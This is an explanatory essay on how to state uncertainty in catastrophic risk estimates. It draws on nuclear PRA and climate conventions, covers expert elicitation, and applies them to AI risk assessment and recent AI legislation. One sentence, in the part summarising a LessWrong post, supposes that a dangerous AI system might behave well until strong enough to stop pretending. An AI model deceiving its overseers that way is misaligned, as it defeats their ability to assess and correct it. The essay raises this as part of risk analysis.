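# Stating Uncertainty in Catastrophic Risk Estimates: Climate and Nuclear Conventions Applied to AI

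## Why intervals around risk figures need a convention

A catastrophic risk estimate is a judgement of how often a very harmful event happens, or how likely it is within a stated time. Nuclear engineers make such estimates for reactor accidents, climate scientists make them for the loss of an ice sheet, and researchers, companies and governments now make them for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these events are rare and some have never happened, so the estimates rely far more on models and expert judgement than on counts of past cases. A careful assessor therefore gives a range as well as a single figure. Nuclear safety and climate science each have long-standing conventions for what such a range means, but AI practitioners have no shared convention.

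Suppose an assessor studies an industrial accident that would kill hundreds of people. The assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the accident happens more often than once in 1,000 years, a 5% chance that it happens more often than once in 100 years, and a 5% chance that it happens less often than once in 10,000 years. Every row of this table correctly reports that same belief.

| What the assessor reports | Figure |
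|---|---|
| Median annual frequency | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mean annual frequency | 1 in 375 |
| 50% credible interval for the annual frequency | 1 in 2,570 to 1 in 390 |
| 90% credible interval for the annual frequency | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 99% credible interval for the annual frequency | 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 27 |
| 90% credible interval for the probability of at least one accident in 30 years | 0.3% to 26% |

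If one reader saw only the first row and another saw only the second, they would think that two assessors disagreed by a factor of nearly three. Someone who saw only the last row might not guess that it was about the same accident.

### The terms in the table

An annual frequency is the average number of events per year over the long run. It can be larger than 1, as it is for house fires in a city. A probability is the chance that a stated event happens in a stated period, so it cannot exceed 1. For a rare event and a period of one year, the two numbers are almost equal, but the difference grows as the period lengthens. If accidents occur independently at a constant annual rate λ, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). A rate of 1 in 100 per year therefore gives a probability of 26% over 30 years, rather than the 30% obtained by multiplying the rate by the number of years.

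The assessor does not know the true frequency, so they assign a probability distribution over its possible values. Percentiles mark positions in that distribution. The 5th percentile here is 1 in 10,000, because the assessor gives a 5% chance that the true frequency is lower than that. The median is the 50th percentile, which the true frequency is equally likely to be above or below. The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability.

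The mean and median are equal when a distribution is symmetrical, but beliefs about rare events seldom are. A frequency cannot fall below zero but can turn out to be many times higher than expected, so the distribution has a long tail of high values that pulls the mean above the median. In the example, the 5% of the distribution above 1 in 100 accounts for about 40% of the mean, while the lower half accounts for only 8%.

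The table assumes a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for quantities that are uncertain by factors rather than by fixed amounts. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is as likely to be at least ten times the median as it is to be at most a tenth of it. Risk analysts describe the spread with the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median and is 10 here. The standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(error factor)/1.645, and the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). The mean is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 2.7 times for 10, and 8.5 times for 30, so the choice between reporting the mean and the median matters more as uncertainty grows.

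A credible interval is a range that, on the assessor's judgement and evidence, contains the true value with a stated probability. The confidence interval of classical statistics looks the same in print and means something else. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and it makes no probability claim about any single interval. Take a type of plant with 50 years of operation and no accident. The standard calculation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6 in 100 per year, because at any higher rate a clean record of that length would turn up less than 5% of the time. The assessor in the example, who also knows how the safety systems work, puts the 95th percentile at 1 in 100. Neither figure is a mistake. But with a short record and no events, which is the normal position for catastrophes, the confidence bound is too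 loose to help much, and the ranges that people publish are mostly credible intervals whatever their authors call them. (Climate assessments use "confidence" in yet another sense, for a qualitative rating of evidence and agreement.)

One printed range can also stand for very different beliefs. If an author gives "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per year" without stating the interval's probability, and we again assume a lognormal distribution, the implied mean can vary by a factor of more than 200. It is about 1 in 670 for a 99% interval, 1 in 375 for a 90% interval, 1 in 200 for an 80% interval, and 1 in 3 for a 50% interval. The last mean is so high because a quarter of the belief lies above 1 in 100, some of it very far above. An assessor that unsure should probably abandon the lognormal, but the reader can't tell from the range whether this is the case.

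### Why nuclear safety and climate science needed rules

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents occur by modelling the sequences of events that lead to them and assigning each step a probability. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) identify the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the method's landmark. The study made the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as damage to the reactor core, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from a starting fault, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Multiplying the frequency of the starting fault by the probabilities along each path, then adding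 the results for the paths that end in the accident, gives the accident's estimated frequency.

Every input to that calculation is uncertain, so results are hard to compare if analysts each choose their own way to summarize the uncertainty. Suppose an accident sequence needs three independent failures, each with a lognormal uncertainty of error factor 10. The mean for the whole sequence is then 19 times the median. An analyst who multiplies the three 95th percentiles together gets a figure 1,000 times the median, although the true 95th percentile of the product is only 54 times the median. Two competent teams could therefore model the same reactor and report results that nobody can compare with each other or with a regulator's safety goal. As early as 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its error bounds.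 Nuclear analysts now commonly report a mean together with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess published research, and it does no research of its own. Hundreds of authors write each report, and physicists, economists and ecologists express doubt differently. Governments reading the summaries could not tell whether "probable" in one chapter meant the same as "likely" in another. The problem was mainly one of language, so the IPCC gave all authors common guidance, under which "likely", for example, means a probability of 66–100%.

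Whether these methods carry over to AI is disputed. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical PRA assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system may fail, an assumption that does not fit general-purpose AI in open-ended settings well. They also observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk conveys uncertainty implicitly, through narrative or several scenarios, rather than through explicit probabilities. They describe an adaptation by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-workers in which assessors produce bands of risk and document their assumptions and uncertainty. The objection is a strong one against the models but much weaker against labelling the results, because an assessor with a poor model of AI risk can still state which percentiles a range marks, and arguably has more reason to.

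### What lawmakers ask of AI developers

Several laws and bills now call for AI risk assessments, but none of those described here specifies how a developer must state the uncertainty in its assessment.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to calling for a risk figure. Providers of the most advanced models can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which have applied since August 2025. Signatories commit to systemic risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to large-scale harm, and systemic risk estimation, which assesses how probable and severe that harm is. They must use "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson and colleagues note, the Code does not define the phrase, and researchers do not agree on what the state of the art is. Signatories can express their estimates as a probability distribution,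 a risk score or a matrix in words, so one could report "moderate" and another a full distribution, and both would comply.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires the larger developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but does not specify a method for assessing the risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that state laws of this type also require the harm to come from a "single incident". An earlier federal draft lacked that condition, so a probability computed under one text would not apply under the other. Developers must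 also send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review does not cover how developers express risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on probabilities but does not require anyone to report one. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four others, and it was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). To meet its benchmark of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. Safety engineers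 likewise define risk by the probability and magnitude of harm, a definition that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. The more general ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good outcomes.

This kind of weighing requires the mean, because expected harm is the mean frequency multiplied by the harm. A developer that supplied the median instead would understate the risk by a factor of 2.7 in the example above, and by 8.5 if its error factor were 30. Yet the bill's provisions on assessments and reports require neither a number nor an interval. Developers would publish the results of each risk assessment when they release a model. The largest would also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which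 would report at least every six months on its scope, its methods and the limits on its access. The bill forbids developers to make knowingly inaccurate statements or convey false impressions in their release reports, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But reporting the median of a skewed distribution is not inaccurate, and lawyers could dispute whether it conveys a false impression.

Other terms in the bill are equally vague. The Secretary of Commerce could halt work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" risk but gives no probability or time limit. The gap could be closed without amending the bill, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports, and that power looks broad enough to include a rule on intervals.

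According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, and SB 53 was one of its targets. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. By 4 December 2026, it had two rivals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer proposed the other, the SAFE AI Act, in an outline from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Now a discussion draft, it would place government evaluators inside companies and hold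 models to government-set safety standards. None of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits, and comparable transparency reports from developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that all three rely on methodologies that do not yet exist.

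In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) goes much further than any of these texts and proposes letting a probability trigger regulation directly. A public agency or its contractor would run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the laboratory carries on as planned. A high enough probability would pause development, which would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the threshold for separate study but considers a risk of extinction above 10% within a year plainly enough for immediate action.

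Few published AI risk figures are as well specified as the proposal requires. Every forecast must state five things: the condition it assumes, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population it covers and the causal role of the model. Abaluck's example assumes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is then the probability that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide, with access to the model contributing substantially to the incident.

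Abaluck asks for no interval around the probability, which is defensible because a single probability for a one-off event can already reflect everything the forecaster is unsure about. The assessor of the industrial accident, asked to bet on next year, should quote the mean of 1 in 375 and need not add an interval. Abaluck would also test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, to see whether their probabilities match what happens. But the proposal gives no rule for combining forecasts of the same risk when forecasters disagree, although it calls for a fixed rule to combine different risks into one headline figure, perhaps by taking the largest. If three forecasters put the risk of extinction at 4%, 8% and 20%, their mean is 10.7% and their median is 8%. With the threshold at 10%, a laboratory would have to stop work if the mean were used but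 could continue if the median were used.

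## Defining the quantity and separating chance from lack of knowledge

Three forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 4%, 8% and 20% may not disagree at all if each had a different question in mind. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, points out that people use "risk" for a harmful event, for the activity that causes it and for its probability, and that a probability always refers to a specified event or type of event. "The risk of an AI cyberattack" specifies very little. A version with one answer might read:

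> What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, at least one cyberattack in which an AI agent carries out most of the intrusion causes more than $1 billion in property damage worldwide, if no government tightens its rules on releasing AI models?

Like the forecasts in Abaluck's proposal, this question specifies the event, its severity, the period and the conditions. The words "at least one" make the answer a probability. If the question began "How many times a year, on average," the answer would be a frequency.

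People who repeat a probability can easily leave out the condition attached to it. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that AI reaches human level by 2040, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. If the expert thinks the catastrophe couldn't happen any other way, its unconditional probability is 5%. Either the 10% or the 5% could be published as "the expert's estimate".

The choice between a probability and a frequency also affects what an interval can mean. An interval around a frequency makes sense because the assessor can be wrong about the frequency, but it is much less clear what an interval around a probability describes.

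### Probability of frequency

Nuclear engineers took their distinction between frequency and probability largely from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, by the consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981). The paper defines a frequency as the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. It uses a lottery to set the probability scale. If a basket holds 1,000 numbered coupons, thoroughly mixed, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a number no higher than 632. The person can have the same confidence about the outcome of a horse race that will happen only once.

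They then asked two questions about a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is a single number. The share of heads in 10,000 tosses is an unknown quantity, so the natural answer is a probability distribution over the possible shares, a format that they called "probability of frequency". The distribution also settles the bet on the next toss, because the probability of heads is its mean:

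P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

Here φ is the long-run share of heads and p(φ) is the probability density the person assigns to it. The single number does not determine the distribution. Someone who says 50% may know that the coin is fair, or may know that it has either two heads or two tails and have no idea which.

Kaplan and Garrick wanted this format because people who saw the results of a risk analysis always asked how confident the analysts were in them. They thought this question had no answer if taken literally, because it is about how confident someone is in their own confidence. To make it answerable, they imagined society taking the proposed course of action many times and counting the accidents. Nobody has done this, so the count is uncertain, and an analyst can be, for example, 90% confident that accidents of a given size would occur no more often than a stated rate.

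Engineers now call the chance within the trials aleatory uncertainty. It would remain even if they knew the right model and all its parameters. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about those parameters, about the model, or about what the analysis has left out. In a 1990 article in *Science*, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis similarly distinguished the uncertainty that a model of the world describes from the analyst's doubts about the model's parameters and assumptions. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates the difference with a safety relief valve. Uncertainty about how many times the valve will work before it fails is aleatory, and uncertainty about its true failure rate is epistemic.

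In a reactor PRA, the event trees and fault trees represent aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*). The interval reported with the result therefore describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. It usually covers only uncertainty about parameters, because uncertainty about the model and missing scenarios is harder to quantify.

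### Why an unknown rate changes a 50-year forecast

Suppose an assessor thinks a plant's annual probability of a serious accident is either 2% or 0.02%, considers the two values equally likely, and expects the true value to stay constant. The assessor's probability of an accident next year is the average of the two, 1.01%.

The assessor finds annual accident probabilities of 2% and 0.02% equally credible. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, at the higher probability and 1% at the lower. The assessor's 50-year probability is the average of the two, 32%. Treating the average annual probability of 1.01% as the known rate would give 1 − 0.9899⁵⁰, or 40%, which is too high.

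The 40% is wrong because it treats the years as independent. They would be independent if the assessor knew the rate, but for someone who doesn't, every year without an accident is evidence for the lower rate. Ten safe years reduce the credence in the 2% rate from 50% to 45%, and 49 safe years reduce it to 27%, so the probability of an accident in the 50th year is then only 0.56%. The 32% holds whether or not anyone watches the plant, because it is a forecast made today that averages over both possible rates.

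Not knowing the rate does not make the plant safer on average, because both calculations give an expected 0.5 accidents in 50 years if the plant reopens after each accident and can have at most one a year. But the chance of two or more accidents is 13% with the unknown rate, compared with 9% for a known rate of 1.01%. The same numbers apply to 50 plants of one design running for a single year, if all of them share the unknown rate. A regulator who treated those plants as independent would overestimate the chance of at least one accident and underestimate the chance of several.

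*The role of epistemic vs. aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, a LessWrong forum post, corrects this mistake in its author's earlier argument that if running an AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a 95% chance. The 5% might instead be the probability that the system is dangerous at all. In that case, if a dangerous system would destroy the world on its first day, the five-year risk is still 5%, and surviving that day shows that the system is safe. The author concedes that survival would be weaker evidence in practice, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

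Risk from lack of knowledge can compound too. One commenter on the post imagines a system that fails on 1% of all possible questions, without anyone knowing which ones. The system is not random, but each new question carries its own risk of roughly 1%, so the chance of at least one failure in 100 questions is about 63%. Risk compounds this way when each trial has its own unknown, but more slowly or not at all when one unknown governs every trial.

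### Two-loop simulation

Real models have many uncertain inputs, so analysts usually simulate the average rather than work it out by hand. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The two-loop version keeps chance and lack of knowledge apart. For the plant, it runs as follows:

1. In the outer loop, draw an annual probability from the assessor's distribution, which here means 2% or 0.02% with equal chances.
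2. In the inner loop, hold that value fixed and simulate 10,000 histories of 50 years, drawing at random whether each year has an accident.
3. Record the share of histories with at least one accident, which will be close to 64% or 1%.
4. Go back to the outer loop, draw again, and repeat the process 1,000 times.
5. Report the mean of the 1,000 shares, about 32%, together with their spread.

This takes ten million simulated histories. An analyst who needs only the 32% can use a single loop that draws one rate and one history on each pass. SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, uses a single loop for its risk estimates. The rate must stay fixed within each history, because drawing a new one for every simulated year makes the years independent again and gives 40% again.

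In *Development of a Computational Framework of Uncertainty Analysis for Level 2 PSA*, Muramatsu, Himi and Amagasa used the two loops to study how much radioactive material a damaged reactor might release. Each pass of their outer loop produced a curve showing how often releases exceed each size. After many passes, they marked the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the curves at each release size.

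Not every decision needs this much work. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, described six levels of treatment, which the plant can illustrate.

| Level | What the analyst provides | The plant over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Identification of the hazard | A serious accident is possible |
| 1 | Worst case | The accident happens and does the greatest possible harm |
| 2 | Plausible upper bound | 64% chance of at least one accident |
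| 3 | Best estimate | 0.5 accidents expected |
| 4 | One distribution that merges chance and lack of knowledge | 68% chance of no accident, 19% of one, 13% of two or more |
| 5 | Separate distributions for chance and lack of knowledge | 64% chance of at least one accident if the annual probability is 2%, and 1% if it is 0.02%, each equally credible |

Level 0 can be enough when a precaution is cheap and the decision is clear. Level 2 is common in engineering, but Paté-Cornell warned that ranking risks by their upper bounds may not give the same order as ranking them by their means. For example, a second plant with a known annual accident probability of 1.5% has a 53% chance of an accident in 50 years. The first plant looks worse by its upper bound of 64%, but its mean is only 32%. Level 5 is worth the extra work when someone could still find out which value is right. If an inspection would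 reveal the first plant's true rate, the owner could use the result to decide whether to close it, but nobody could work out the value of that inspection from the level 4 figures.

### How much the split depends on the model

The problem with level 5 is that the width of the interval depends on what the analyst decides to call chance. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. An uncertainty can therefore change category when someone adopts a different model or obtains a new instrument.

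Suppose that the plant's two possible rates come from a faulty weld, which half of all plants of this type received during construction. An analyst who treats the welding as chance reports a 32% probability of an accident over 50 years, with no interval. A colleague who has the same beliefs about the plant, but treats its weld as a fact that nobody has checked, reports a range of 1% to 64%, with a mean of 32%. The NRC lecture has a similar example, a crack whose growth depends on the material around it. The material is a matter of chance if the question concerns a weld location picked at random, and of lack of knowledge if it concerns a particular one.

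A U.S. National Academies panel reviewed a method for estimating earthquake hazard that relies heavily on separating chance from lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The panel's *Treatment of Uncertainty* compares two ways to model a site in the eastern United States. Analysts can assume that earthquakes strike at random across a region, or that they come from particular faults whose number and positions are unknown. The mean hazard is about the same either way, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty, which shifts every percentile curve, including the median. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally lack of knowledge. It also doubted that the labels matter to a bettor, who should accept the same odds on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is all chance, as after the coin has landed but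 nobody has looked.

Published intervals are hard to compare when the division between chance and lack of knowledge is a matter of judgement. Muramatsu and colleagues had to judge how much of the uncertainty in each input was aleatory, or due to chance, and chose 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If they had chosen 100% for every input, their 5th and 95th percentile curves would have been identical. An AI developer could likewise narrow its interval, without learning anything, by treating the skill of future attackers as chance rather than as something it has not yet studied.

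The distinction is still useful for deciding what to research. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of a detection system that produces false alarms. Experiments can reduce uncertainty about how often they occur, but the timing of the next one will remain random. The distinction also matters for calculation, since the 50-year forecast for the plant was correct only because the assessor separated the unknown rate from the yearly chance. Analysts can test the effect of the ambiguity. A team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) set out to do this for a reactor safety model by relabelling inputs and checking whether the findings that mattered to a decision changed. If they do change, readers need to know which labels the analyst chose and why.

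### What an interval around a one-off probability can mean

Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody will observe its frequency. A strict subjectivist, for whom every probability is a degree of belief, therefore gives a single number. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that the only kind of uncertainty is lack of knowledge. On this view, someone who reports a 5% probability of extinction this century is wrong to add an interval of 1% to 20%, because the 5% should already include all their doubts.

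De Finetti could still make sense of intervals for repeatable events. He proved that if someone thinks the order of results in an endless series of trials makes no difference to their probabilities, that person must bet as if there were a fixed but unknown frequency with a probability distribution over it. The plant's two possible rates are a convenient way to describe such bets. This account doesn't apply to extinction, because there is no series of trials to bet on.

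Readers care whether an estimate comes from years of study or a moment's thought, but they can't tell from a single number. Aven (2010) addresses this by describing a risk with a subjective probability together with the background knowledge and assumptions behind it. This is probably what many people want when they ask for an interval, and it fits the strict view.

Others do allow an interval, but they mean different things by it. An assessor can borrow Kaplan and Garrick's thought experiment and imagine running the century many times, but must then say what stays the same between runs. If everything does and the world is deterministic, every run ends the same way, so the frequency of extinction is either 0 or 100%. An assessor who puts the probability at 10% would then have a 90% interval of 0 to 100%, which is useless. If elections, discoveries and accidents vary between runs while the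 difficulty of controlling AI stays fixed, the frequency can fall between 0 and 100%. The interval then reflects uncertainty about how difficult control is, and holding different things fixed would give a different interval.

An interval can also describe how much an assessor expects their estimate to change. According to work by Daniele Veneziano, cited by the National Academies panel, a decision maker needs only the mean if the estimated earthquake hazard at a site is unlikely to change during a project's life. If the estimate might change, they should allow for that, because a rise above the regulatory limit could force an expensive retrofit, while a fall would save little. Similarly, an assessor of extinction risk could say that their probability is 5% today and that they are 90% confident their estimate in 2030 will be between 1% and 15%. The mean of the estimates they expect to hold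 in 2030 must be 5%; otherwise, they should revise today's estimate.

This interval is the easiest to check, because someone can ask the assessor again in 2030. But if no informative evidence will arrive by then, the interval shrinks to a point, however little the assessor knows.

The panel suggested publishing each expert's mean hazard as a rough guide to where opinion might move, rather than forecasting these revisions, which it thought would take too much work. It acknowledged that this approach is not entirely satisfactory, because it assumes that new evidence will prove one of the present experts right. The range across experts also describes the group, and may not match what any one expert believes. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, the range will be narrow and falsely reassuring.

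In the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, an assessor can give a range instead of a single number. An assessor with a range of 1% to 20% would bet on extinction at any price below 1%, bet against it at any price above 20%, and decline both sides in between. These bets are hypothetical too, because nobody could collect on a bet that extinction will happen. The assessor assigns no relative likelihoods to the values inside the range, so it has no mean or percentiles and cannot be called a 90% interval. To calculate a single expected harm, of the kind that the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks calls for, someone must first choose a number from the range.

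## Obtaining probability distributions from experts

The numbers in an interval usually come from experts, whatever meaning the assessor gives the interval. Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining those numbers, and it can be a very large job. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years for NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants.

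AI elicitations are much smaller. In 2025, SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help a moderately skilled criminal group attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett, et al., 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks, et al., 2025) gives the results. Most elicitations follow roughly the same steps, but some steps have much better evidence behind them than others.

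### The steps and the evidence for them

SaferAI approached 43 experts who had an established record in cybersecurity or had taken part in similar studies. Nine accepted, and nobody knows whether the other 34 would have answered differently. Recruitment is hard because the experts need to understand both the hazard and AI, and Jackson and colleagues report that such people are scarce. In 2011, the ecologist Mark Burgman and co-workers found that experts largely agreed about which of their peers were best, but that these rankings poorly predicted how well each person answered test questions. This favours choosing a panel for variety rather than reputation. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested using superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It is unclear whether a generalist can judge how much an AI capability helps with one step of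 a cyberattack.

The organisers then brief every expert with the same evidence and the same precisely worded questions. SaferAI's experts saw baseline figures for attacks without AI and descriptions of tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They estimated a parameter's value, assuming that a given task was the hardest one the attackers' AI model could solve more than 90% of the time. Experts do not always use the briefing. One of the nine gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

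Experts can learn how often their ranges miss the true value by answering practice questions with known answers. SaferAI included some simple practice questions and advice on forecasting. The best evidence for training comes from a U.S. government forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Less than an hour of instruction in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' accuracy by 6–11%. But they were predicting political events whose outcomes would soon be known, so the benefit may not carry over to catastrophes.

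Experts make their first estimates alone, so that the first or most senior person to speak doesn't set the answer for everyone. Making the estimates can take a lot of work. SaferAI's ransomware model needed 50 for a full set, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of AI capability, and each came with a range and a written reason. To reduce the work, SaferAI left out probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI. Even so, one model could take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

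Next, the experts compare their answers and revise them in private. SaferAI held an online workshop at which superforecasters questioned the reasons behind the estimates. The evidence for a second round is fairly good. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999 and found that Delphi panels beat a simple pooling of individual answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. In an Australian trial of the IDEA protocol, 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 future outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Pooled group estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly because it revealed that people had understood the same question differently.

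Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than it looks. Lorenz and Fritz found that SaferAI's experts moved towards the panel average in the second round. People may do this because they have heard a good argument or out of deference, and the spread of answers narrows either way.

Finally, the organisers record the questions, the evidence, both rounds of estimates and the reasons given. Written reasons help others find errors. SaferAI tested this by falsifying three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with their rationales, and sending all twelve to a reviewer, who objected to the three false ones. The test used only one reviewer, in a field with more incident data than most areas of catastrophic AI risk.

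### What the main protocols produce

| Protocol | What experts provide | How they interact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Whatever the organisers ask for, with reasons | Anonymously, through summaries | A group estimate or ranking |
| IDEA | A low, a high, a best guess and their confidence in the range | Direct discussion between two private rounds | An average of individual estimates |
| SHELF | Their own percentiles, then a joint judgement | A workshop with a facilitator | One agreed distribution |
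| Cooke's method | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, including for test questions | Often little | A distribution weighted by test performance |
| SSHAC | Data, rival models and weights for those models | Workshops with assigned roles | A distribution meant to cover all defensible views |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator collects experts' estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary that includes the outliers' arguments, and repeats the process until the answers settle. The method sets out how experts communicate, not what they estimate, so a Delphi study does not have to include probabilities. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts compared the severity of AI risks and judged which groups are most exposed to each risk and which should do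 the most about it.

IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is a version of Delphi in which experts talk to each other directly and don't have to agree. It grew out of ecology, where people often have to make decisions with incomplete data (Hemming and Burgman, 2018, *Who to Trust?*). In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest that conservation managers still rely on informal judgement because many structured protocols do not allow for their limited time and money. IDEA does allow for these limits, which also makes it attractive to small AI safety organisations.

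The Sheffield framework (SHELF) produces a single distribution from a group of experts. Each expert first writes down their own judgements, such as a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each set and displays the curves for discussion. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Experts can keep their own opinions, and the analyst doesn't need a formula to combine them. However, the final distribution doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, and a forceful speaker can skew it towards their own view if the facilitator is weak.

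Only Cooke's method tests the experts as part of the protocol. The mathematician Roger Cooke added "seed" questions. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will, and gives more weight to the experts who score better. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and co-workers used the method to ask 22 specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. Each expert gave three percentiles each for accumulation, runoff and discharge, for every combination of three ice sheets, four dates and two warming scenarios, a total of 216 numbers in addition to the seed questions.

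With ten seed questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about one answer. Such an expert would miss five or more only about once in 600 tests, so an analyst would have good reason to distrust anyone who did. Smaller calibration errors are much harder to detect. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the answer only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of missing no more than two. The test is weaker still if the seed questions are related, since ten questions about ice melt in one warm summer may carry little more information than two or three. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. Even with a correction, doing well on questions with known answers doesn't show that an expert will also do well on a catastrophe that has never happened.

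The nuclear industry's SSHAC process takes its name from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. In the 1980s, two large studies had given very different earthquake hazards for the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and the committee concluded in 1997 that most of the pitfalls in such work were procedural rather than technical. (The National Academies panel that questioned the division between chance and lack of knowledge was reviewing this committee's report.) The process gives people distinct roles. Resource experts supply data, proponents argue for particular models, and evaluators must weigh all the models impartially, including any that they built themselves. There are four levels of study:

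1. A small team evaluates the published data and models.
2. The team also contacts the people behind the data and models.
3. The team brings these people together in workshops to present and challenge each other's work, while a review panel follows the project throughout.
4. Several evaluators each build their own distribution, and a facilitator combines them.

*Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (Kammerer and Ake, 2012) gives the NRC's guidance for the two most demanding levels, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) updates it. A higher level costs more and is meant to give more assurance that no defensible view is missing. The resulting interval is not necessarily narrower and may well be wider.

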